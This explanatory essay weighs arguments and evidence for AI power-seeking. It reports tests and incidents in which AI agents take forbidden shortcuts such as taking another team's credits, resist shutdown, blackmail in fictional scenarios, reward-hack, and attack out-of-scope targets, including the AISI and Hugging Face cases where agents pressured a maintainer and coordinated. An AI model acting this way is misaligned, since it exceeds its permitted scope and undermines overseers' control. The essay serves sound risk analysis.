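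Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but their case doesn't support a figure that low. If counting arguments provide no evidence, rejecting them should leave us with whatever probability the rest of our evidence suggests. To get down to 0.1%, they need positive evidence that training disfavours scheming, and their essay offers only brief arguments for that. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving.

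### Turner's later view of his theorems

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner includes his own two published papers among the irrelevant counting arguments. Elsewhere he has said that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. He thinks people, himself included, have misunderstood what a reward function is, though he hasn't found an error in the proofs.

In the theorems, a reward function defines an agent's goal, and the agent achieves that goal as fully as possible. In the training of a real network, reward is a number that determines how strongly an update reinforces what the network has just done. The trained network may pursue something that usually accompanied reward, or it may follow a set of habits that no simple reward function describes. The theorems therefore support the claim that most reward functions would lead a perfect agent to seek power, but not the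 claim that training with most reward functions would produce a system that seeks power. Turner thinks the theorems may still be informative about a system that represents a goal internally and uses it to plan. To apply them to such a system, we would need to know which internal goals training tends to produce.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence from *success-conditioned convergence*, the claim that most plans that would achieve some very hard task are dangerous, whatever the planner's final goal. People often confuse the two. Suppose the most reliable plan for a task is dangerous and works 90% of the time, while the best safe plan works 85% of the time. The gap of five percentage points, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*, depends on the world, but whether a system accepts the lower chance of success depends on the system.

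Turner allows that systems trained very hard to succeed might choose dangerous plans by default, partly because such plans are so numerous. This weaker conjecture is a causal claim about training, which experiments could test. He also directed his criticism of counting arguments at the fear that schemers will emerge merely from larger language models with light fine-tuning. He exempted systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Those systems worry him a good deal, and they now make up much of what the leading developers build.

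### From flawed training to dangerous goals

A better argument for expecting dangerous goals would identify specific ways training goes wrong. Thorstad calls the leading candidate the *argument from misalignment*. Its first premise is that people will soon deploy many AI systems with goals that are undesirable to humans. Its second is that such systems would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree.

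Two kinds of failure provide most of the support for the first premise. One is *reward mis-specification*, in which developers reward something other than what they care about. One system, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face once it let go, and it flipped the brick over instead. Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

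The other kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and left the chests shut. An agent trained to harvest trees where they were abundant kept chopping at full speed elsewhere until no trees were left.

Developers might notice such goals and correct them, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a more capable system could prevent this. A system with wide-ranging misaligned goals would behave as people prefer for as long as it expected them to penalise it otherwise. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly. This explains how power-seeking goals could survive training, which a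 count of possible goals does not. But the explanation assumes that the system already has these goals and can tell training from deployment, so it needs separate evidence that ordinary training produces such a system.

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but he denies that the examples show misalignment severe enough to make a system disempower humanity. He also thinks that the examples depend on very simple systems. A game-playing agent isn't taught what keys are for, whereas a language model is trained on text about nearly every area of human life. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained that a cure was meant to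 save lives and prevent suffering. It also dismissed the idea of collecting keys and ignoring chests.

These answers are good evidence against the old worry, illustrated by Russell's machine, that a system will go wrong by taking an instruction literally. A system that understands what people mean by an instruction is much less likely to make that mistake. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a confidence trickster may understand his victim's wishes. Thorstad's test also measures what a model says about an imaginary case, where it gives up nothing by politely refusing.

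Later research on GPT-4o shows that such answers depend only loosely on the model's moral knowledge. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave the model further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or power. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples had the same flawed code but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model presumably knew as much about right and wrong after the training as before, but used that knowledge differently.

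In a second experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments from the AI company Anthropic in which the cheats worked (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious actors in tests and to try to sabotage the code of a safety research project. Standard safety training using ordinary chat made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, so a conversation like Thorstad's could easily have missed the problem.

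Neither experiment supports the counting argument. If training filled in a system's unseen preferences at random, training GPT-4o on a little flawed code should have produced unrelated oddities. Instead, it moved the model towards a pattern familiar from fiction, the malicious machine. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model went on cheating. The number of possible goals was the same with and without that instruction, but the instruction changed which goals training made likely.

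The experiments undermine Thorstad's inference from moral understanding to safe goals, because they produced broadly misaligned behaviour in systems that understood morality well. But they don't show how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour, because Betley and colleagues chose data that would elicit it, and MacDiarmid and colleagues made sure their model knew how to cheat before giving it an opportunity to do so.

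## How often have AI systems taken power-seeking actions?

AI systems have taken actions that look like power-seeking in many tests and in a few real incidents. Measured rates range from zero to more than 70% of runs but are hard to compare because each test counts something different.

The same act can also have different causes. Suppose the coffee robot forces a locked door. It may be trying to reach the coffee, which is its assigned task. Its owner may have told it to open every door. It may think it is playing a burglar in a story. Or it may want the room for some purpose of its own. Forcing the door is an instrumental goal in the first and last cases, but only the last case involves a final goal that nobody gave the robot.

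### The tests of 2025

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed language models in fictional companies as agents that could face replacement. Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they met obstacles to their goals, according to a version of the study's text reprinted as survey material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The blackmail scenarios were designed to make the harmful act useful, since they gave the model a chance to prevent something that was about to happen. The study therefore shows that models can choose harmful means when a goal is threatened, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

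The same year, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether models resist being shut down. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, they told the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted it as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reviews the criticisms of both kinds of test. A model may treat a fictional scenario as a role to play, and Anthropic's own experiments found that a model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it was being tested. Palisade found high rates of sabotage, but a follow-up analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions. A model given a set of problems to finish may not know whether a shutdown notice overrides that task. *Revisiting the shutdown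 problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Even the positive results support only the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, not that future systems would do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

### Rates when the agent has an honest way to finish

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed a benchmark to avoid these problems. It has seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when the budget falls short. Each has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or disabling a shutdown control. They ran ten models three times on each task under each of eight conditions, or 1,680 runs in total. Automatic checks of files and settings determined whether the model had taken the shortcut.

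After two corrections by hand, they counted shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models took them in 57 of 336 runs (17%), and the other eight models in 29 of 1,344 (2.2%). Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, took none in 168 runs each. The conditions also mattered:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route open | 4 |
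| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

The rules permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 runs counted in the 5.1% rate. Without the two conditions that permitted it, the rate of disobedience is 68 in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%.

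This pattern fits Carlsmith's account of incentives. When the official route was open, models finished the task 98.9% of the time, so a shortcut could barely improve their chance of success. Blocking that route made the best alternative to the shortcut much worse. Calling the task critical raised the value of success by either route, which gave models no new reason to prefer the shortcut.

A separate audit confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases the model took the shortcut to complete its assigned task. In 74 of these it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence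 of coherent planning against users, and they warn that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, used a narrower definition of power-seeking: gaining resources, evading oversight or resisting termination *beyond what the task required*. They had leading language models administer a simulated computer system and, after correcting for bias with human-labelled examples, estimated rates of between 0 and about 5% for each model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test.

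Azarm and Wei found other failures to be more pronounced, including resistance to changes in the model's goals, which they count separately from power-seeking. But keeping one's goals is on Bostrom's list, and is the only item there that Gallow's analysis supports. A low rate of power-seeking in Azarm and Wei's sense therefore doesn't mean that convergent behaviour was equally rare.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses another definition. A language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for unrequested intermediate goals, such as self-preservation or deception, that serve the assigned goal. In one prompt, the tested model must help organise a climate conference with "maximum positive impact" and describe how it would handle the situation. This measures what a model writes about a scenario, whereas *Instrumental Choices* measures what it does. The choice of definition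 also affects how to classify the robot at the locked door. If forcing the door is the only way to reach the coffee, doing so counts as power-seeking under a definition based on forbidden shortcuts, but not under one based on trying to gain more than the task requires.

### Attacks during cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. Because the definition covers only actions that serve the assigned goal, this figure doesn't show whether a model has other goals.

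A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access switched on and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

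AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope, but in others it behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI couldn't establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, so the incident doesn't fully rule out role-play.

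AISI then simulated this kind of situation, using other language models to produce the network's responses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

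OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains another set of AISI's results. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified signs of this. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

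OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident described below, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether models faced with difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their permitted targets. At Astra's launch, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both tests measure whether a model stays within its authorised scope, but they rank the models differently, so neither figure can be taken as a model's general tendency to exceed that scope.

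Rates were far lower in ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user asked for an automated helper and Astra gave it wider permissions than the job needed. This is a clear case of taking surplus power, though the helper still served the user's request. The monitor didn't classify any action by either model as part of a broader misaligned plan.

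### What did the Hugging Face agents want?

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

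In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon found a way to produce the proof without doing the task, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

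Instructions don't explain the attack, since agents joined it despite recognising that it was out of scope. The assigned task explains it only partly, because OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a weakness, but they were trying to get a passing score whether or not they had exploited it. This resembles training failures in which a system pursues something that usually accompanies reward. So the agents' goal may have differed from the one OpenAI assigned, but it was still closely tied to the test and doesn't suggest a wider ambition.

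The case is still good evidence that a narrow goal can lead agents to seek power. Access to another organisation's systems and the help of hundreds of other agents would be useful for many goals, and these agents sought both to pass a test. But wanting to pass their own tests doesn't explain everything they did. Some agents took part in experiments because the results would help the group, even though this risked failing their own tasks.

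The incident doesn't provide a useful rate of power-seeking. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 3.5% of them took part. The agents also influenced one another. Of 30 that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent, so the attack is better treated as one event with 700 participants than as 700 separate decisions. The investigators also relied on AI agents to analyse much of the material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

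### What a rate can show

A small number of runs is consistent with a wide range of rates, even when the runs are independent. The table gives 95% intervals, calculated as if all the runs were independent.

| Test | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's incident, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |
| Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
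| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| AISI's simulation of Astra, internet not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9.5% to 15% |
| The same, internet ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

The 8.2% figure is an average over the mix of models that AISI ran, and more runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised it. The interval around it is also too narrow, because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

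A model can behave this way occasionally and still show no cases in testing. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would contain no cases about 5% of the time. By the same standard, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which showed no cases in 168 runs, could have rates of nearly 2% in that benchmark.

These intervals account only for chance variation between repeats of the same test, not for the possibility that a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

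These rates also don't measure the share of possible goals that favour power-seeking. Repeated runs sample the behaviour of one trained model on one assigned task. To estimate that share, researchers would have to draw the agent's final goals from some distribution, keep its options fixed, and count how often it sought power. Changing the task in the prompt is a poor substitute because any values the model acquired in training stay the same. The seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* do vary the immediate aim, and three of them account for 73 of the 86 cases. But the shortcuts also differ between tasks, so this unevenness may reflect the shortcuts rather than the aims.

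### Convergence, or scenarios built to produce it?

The best evidence for convergence is that, when the rules permitted a shortcut, models took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. Agents from different developers have also used similar means, such as gaining access and hiding what they did, without anyone telling them to. A defender of convergence can add that this evidence counts even though people assigned the tasks. Omohundro's chess robot also had an assigned goal, and he argued that it would still seek resources and resist being switched off.

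However, testers chose or accidentally created situations in which the forbidden action was useful, often because the permitted one couldn't work. Most of the dramatic cases also come from cybersecurity tests, where the assigned task is to break into systems. Small changes to a test can remove most of the behaviour. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a policy reminder reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

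This sensitivity is a serious objection to treating any of the rates as typical, but it is weaker evidence about why the models acted as they did. A clearer rule might work by correcting the model's misunderstanding of what it was allowed to do, which would count against an explanation in terms of instrumental goals. Or it might make the model more reluctant to use a means it still recognises as useful, as Carlsmith's account would predict. AISI's comparison of 60 cases with 2 can't distinguish these explanations. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, because the models had usually opened the relevant rules first, though they may not have understood them.

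The results therefore support a limited pursuit claim, that current agents sometimes use forbidden means when these help with an assigned task. They don't support strong convergence, because most of the rates are well below one half, and the 13 of 18 comes from two models on tasks selected for their high rates. The results are even weaker evidence for catastrophic pursuit, which would require an agent to seek far more power than its task needs. Azarm and Wei's definition comes closest to measuring this excess, and the highest rate they found for any model was about 5%.

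## How likely must power-seeking be for an argument about AI risk to succeed?

How likely power-seeking must be for an argument about AI risk to succeed depends on the argument's conclusion. If an AI system has a 5% chance of seeking more power than its task needs, we shouldn't predict that it will, but that chance might be a good reason not to release the system. Writers on the subject draw at least three conclusions: that catastrophe is the default outcome, that some deployed systems will seek power, and that the risk is too high to ignore.

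### What each conclusion needs

The claim about the default outcome is the most ambitious. Gallow quotes Bostrom's statement that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Gallow adds that Bostrom hedged this, writing only that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing such an outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, was more definite, writing in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die.

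If "default" means "more likely than not", the combined probability of all the steps from the system's goals to the catastrophe must exceed 50%. Suppose attempts to disempower humanity succeed 80% of the time. The probability that the system makes an attempt must then be above 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If attempts succeed less than half the time, catastrophe isn't the default even if the system is certain to try. Strong convergence therefore doesn't establish that catastrophe is more likely than not, since it requires only that power-seeking have a probability above 50%, and the power sought may be modest. "Default" can also mean what would happen if nobody took precautions. The claim is then compatible with a low overall risk, but catastrophe must still be highly probable without precautions.

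Carlsmith's claim that some deployed systems will seek power is about a population of systems, so it could be true even if 999 in every 1,000 never do.

Tarsney remarks that even odds of power-seeking would be more than enough to worry about, so the worry doesn't require a prediction that an agent will seek power. He says that getting from convergence to catastrophic risk takes two further premises. The first is that it is hard to be very confident, before a new agent is first deployed, that training has removed a default tendency. The second is that a superhuman agent that wants power would endanger humanity. It might disempower people, use its power for a final goal that is disastrous for them, or kill or enslave them so that they can't threaten it. Tarsney defends only the premise about convergence, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

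| What we know about power-seeking | What it licenses | Further premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is more likely than chance (weak convergence) | No conclusion about risk until we know the actual probability | How far above chance it is, and what chance would be |
| A given system will probably seek some power (strong convergence) | A prediction about that system | For any harm, how much power it will seek and by what means |
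| Each of many systems has a small chance of seeking power on a harmful scale | "Some deployed systems will seek power" | The systems are numerous and behave independently enough |
| Catastrophic pursuit has a small but real probability | "The risk is too high to ignore" | The chance of success, the size of the loss, and a precaution that is worth its cost |
| Catastrophic pursuit is very likely | "Catastrophe is the default outcome" | Attempts usually succeed, and disempowerment is a catastrophe |

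### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assigns a probability to each premise of an argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The table calls these systems "advanced agents".

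| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than agents that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage, say | 65% |
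| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He warns against relying on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, still put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or disempower humanity in double digits, though that estimate isn't tied to the six premises or to 2070.

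The 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate every system in the tests described above. If we treated the first two premises as certain and kept the other four figures, the product would be 9.9%.

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is the probability that *some* deployed agents, anywhere in the world, would seek power on a very large scale, given that misaligned agents are easier to build and tempting to deploy. It is not the probability that any one agent with unknown goals would seek power. He left a 35% chance that the premise is false because he expected smaller failures to give people warning, thought the agents might have limited abilities or short time horizons, and noted that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

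If the criticisms of instrumental convergence persuade a reader to lower premise 4 from 65% to 20%, the product falls from 5.1% to 1.6%. If the reader instead became certain of premise 4, the product would rise to only 7.9%. Thorstad points out that convergence also supports premise 3, because alignment looks difficult partly because power would help with most of the goals we might usefully give an agent. If the reader lowers premise 4 to 20% and also halves premise 3 to 20%, the product falls to 0.8%. An objection to convergence can therefore lower the total through both premises without reducing it to zero.

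The probability of the premise also depends on its wording. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a related claim, that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This claim is much easier to satisfy because it sets no minimum for the damage. But anyone who substitutes it for premise 4 must also lower the probability of premise 5. Carlsmith's figures for the two premises, 65% and 40%, multiply to 26%. If we were certain of the weaker claim, the chance that power-seeking would grow into full disempowerment would have to be 26%, not 40%, to leave his overall estimate unchanged. We can't treat minor rule-breaking in tests as proof of premise 4 and still use the 40% figure, which assumes a trillion dollars of damage.

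Carlsmith's 2021 figures don't imply that human disempowerment is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent agent, although Gallow describes him as concluding this. Even assuming that advanced agents are possible and that people have strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 3 to 5 imply only about a 10% chance of disempowerment.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

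Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and Carlsmith, who then worked there, reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and revised their answers. The table shows their median estimates from May 2023 and the running product of those medians.

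| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' product so far | Carlsmith's product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced agents are possible | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 58% | 42% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

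The superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree on the combined probability of the first four premises. Their figures imply a 10% and a 14% chance, respectively, that power-seeking AI systems will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree most about premise 5, that such power-seeking would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Changing only premise 4 in Carlsmith's calculation to the superforecasters' 25% gives a final probability of 2%, whereas changing only premise 5 to their 5% gives 0.6%.

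So a reader could accept that AI systems will seek power on a damaging scale and still think catastrophe very unlikely. We can't tell from the forecasts why the damage would stop short of disempowerment. The agents might not want that much power, which would be a failure of catastrophic pursuit, or people might stop them.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures can differ because the product of a group's median answers needn't equal the median of their overall estimates. Some critics of multi-step arguments also think people underestimate the probability of later steps because they don't fully imagine the earlier ones being true. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general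 intelligence by 2200, if such intelligence exists by 2070.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence only slightly in response. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much to defer to them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He considers premise 6 largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters.

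Disagreements like this one don't seem to disappear with more discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together forecasters who were concerned about AI and others who were sceptical. The groups' estimates of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. The answer to one of the most important short-term questions they identified would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a major fall in population. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

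### One system or many

Even if each AI system is unlikely to seek power, it can be likely that at least one of many will. Suppose developers deploy 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of seeking power on a harmful scale. If the systems are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

But if all 1,000 are copies of one model and share a single disposition, either all seek power or none does, so the chance that any does is still 0.1%.

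| How the 1,000 systems are related | Chance that at least one seeks power | How many do, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten groups of 100, with one disposition in each group | 1% | Usually 100 |
| One disposition shared by all | 0.1% | 1,000 |

On average, one system seeks power in every row. The rows differ in whether the cases are spread out or come together.

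Which row applies depends on what the 0.1% means. It might be a rate of behaviour, where particular circumstances cause a model to take a harmful action in one of every 1,000 tasks. Copies of that model doing unrelated tasks are then roughly independent, and a developer who runs a million tasks a day should expect about 1,000 harmful actions a day. Or the 0.1% might express our uncertainty about the model's goals. In that case, making more copies doesn't raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 63%, because every copy has the same goals. Gallow and Tarsney discuss probabilities of this second kind, which represent an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals.

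Real systems fall between the extremes. Different developers use similar data and methods, so separately trained models may share a flaw. Systems that start out independent can also influence one another, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

### From attempt to success

An AI system that seeks power may fail to get it, and Carlsmith lists many obstacles. The system may have to hide from people who are monitoring it, obtain computing power that others also want, and find workers or automated machinery to act in the physical world. A system that outperforms the best individual at a task may still not outperform a large organisation that has AI systems of its own.

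The chance that a takeover attempt succeeds depends on how many systems act together. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of seeking power. One acting alone would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but all of them together would succeed half the time. If their dispositions are independent, the chance of a successful takeover is about 0.01%. If they share one disposition, it is 0.05%, which is five times as high even though the chance of any attempt falls from about 63% to 0.1%.

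Independent systems would also give people more warning. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries. He doubts this would always be enough, because capabilities might improve too fast for people to respond, and careful developers might lose business to reckless ones.

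He also notes that a sophisticated system is less likely to try to gain power when it would probably fail. It might behave well for a long time after deployment and seek power only when its prospects improve. We therefore can't estimate the risk by multiplying the rate at which today's systems break rules by the chance that a much more capable system would succeed. The more capable system might make fewer attempts and choose the ones most likely to work.

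### When is a precaution worth its cost?

People can have good reason to guard against an event they don't expect. A precaution is worth taking if its drawbacks are smaller than the loss it might prevent multiplied by how much it reduces the probability of that loss.

Suppose a government is considering whether to require $2 billion of tests before companies release a new kind of agent. Without the tests, there is a 10% chance that the agents will seek power against their instructions. If they do, there is a 10% chance that they will cause $1 trillion of damage, so the overall risk of that damage is 1%. The tests would lower this risk to 0.6%. That reduces the expected damage by $4 billion, so the tests are worth their cost.

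If the chance of power-seeking were 5%, the benefit would be $2 billion and the tests would just break even. At 1%, the benefit would be $400 million and the money would be better spent elsewhere. In this example, then, power-seeking has to be at least 5% likely for the argument in favour of testing to succeed. In general, the required probability is

cost ÷ (share of harm prevented × chance that power-seeking causes the harm × size of the loss).

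Whether the tests are justified does not depend directly on either weak or strong convergence. If an agent has ten options, a 5% probability of choosing the power-seeking one is half what chance would give, yet it can still justify the tests. If the probability of power-seeking were one in a million, the tests would be worth only $40,000, even if that probability were far above chance. Someone can therefore consistently reject instrumental convergence altogether and support precautions, or accept weak convergence and oppose them.

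A larger possible loss lowers the required probability of power-seeking only if nothing else changes. If the loss in the example were $100 trillion, a 0.05% chance would be enough. But greater harm is usually harder to bring about. If power-seeking led to the $100 trillion loss in only one of 10,000 cases, the required probability would rise to 50%.

Some people regard human extinction as so bad that no finite number could represent it. The rule then stops being useful, because it would justify any precaution that lowers the probability of extinction at all, whatever the sacrifice. It would even justify conflicting precautions, such as delaying AI to make it safer and hurrying it to help prevent some other catastrophe. The calculation also has to include all of a precaution's downsides, including the benefits people lose while they wait for a useful system.

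### Does policy on this scale need a stronger argument?

Thorstad thinks that concern about existential risk from AI is greater than the arguments for it justify. As evidence of that concern, he cites the international summit that the British prime minister convened in 2023, more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on the problem, and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. He argues that interest on this scale should rest on "a correspondingly strong argument". He regards the argument from power-seeking as one of the two main arguments for concern, and has criticised both. He adds that doubts about such threats make spending on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

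The testing example supports part of this, since expensive policies do need more evidence than cheap ones. If a measure cost $200 billion and prevented the same share of the same harm, no probability of power-seeking would be high enough to justify it. But an argument for a policy can be strong without showing that catastrophe is likely, if it gives good grounds for believing that the probability is small but real and that the policy would reduce it.

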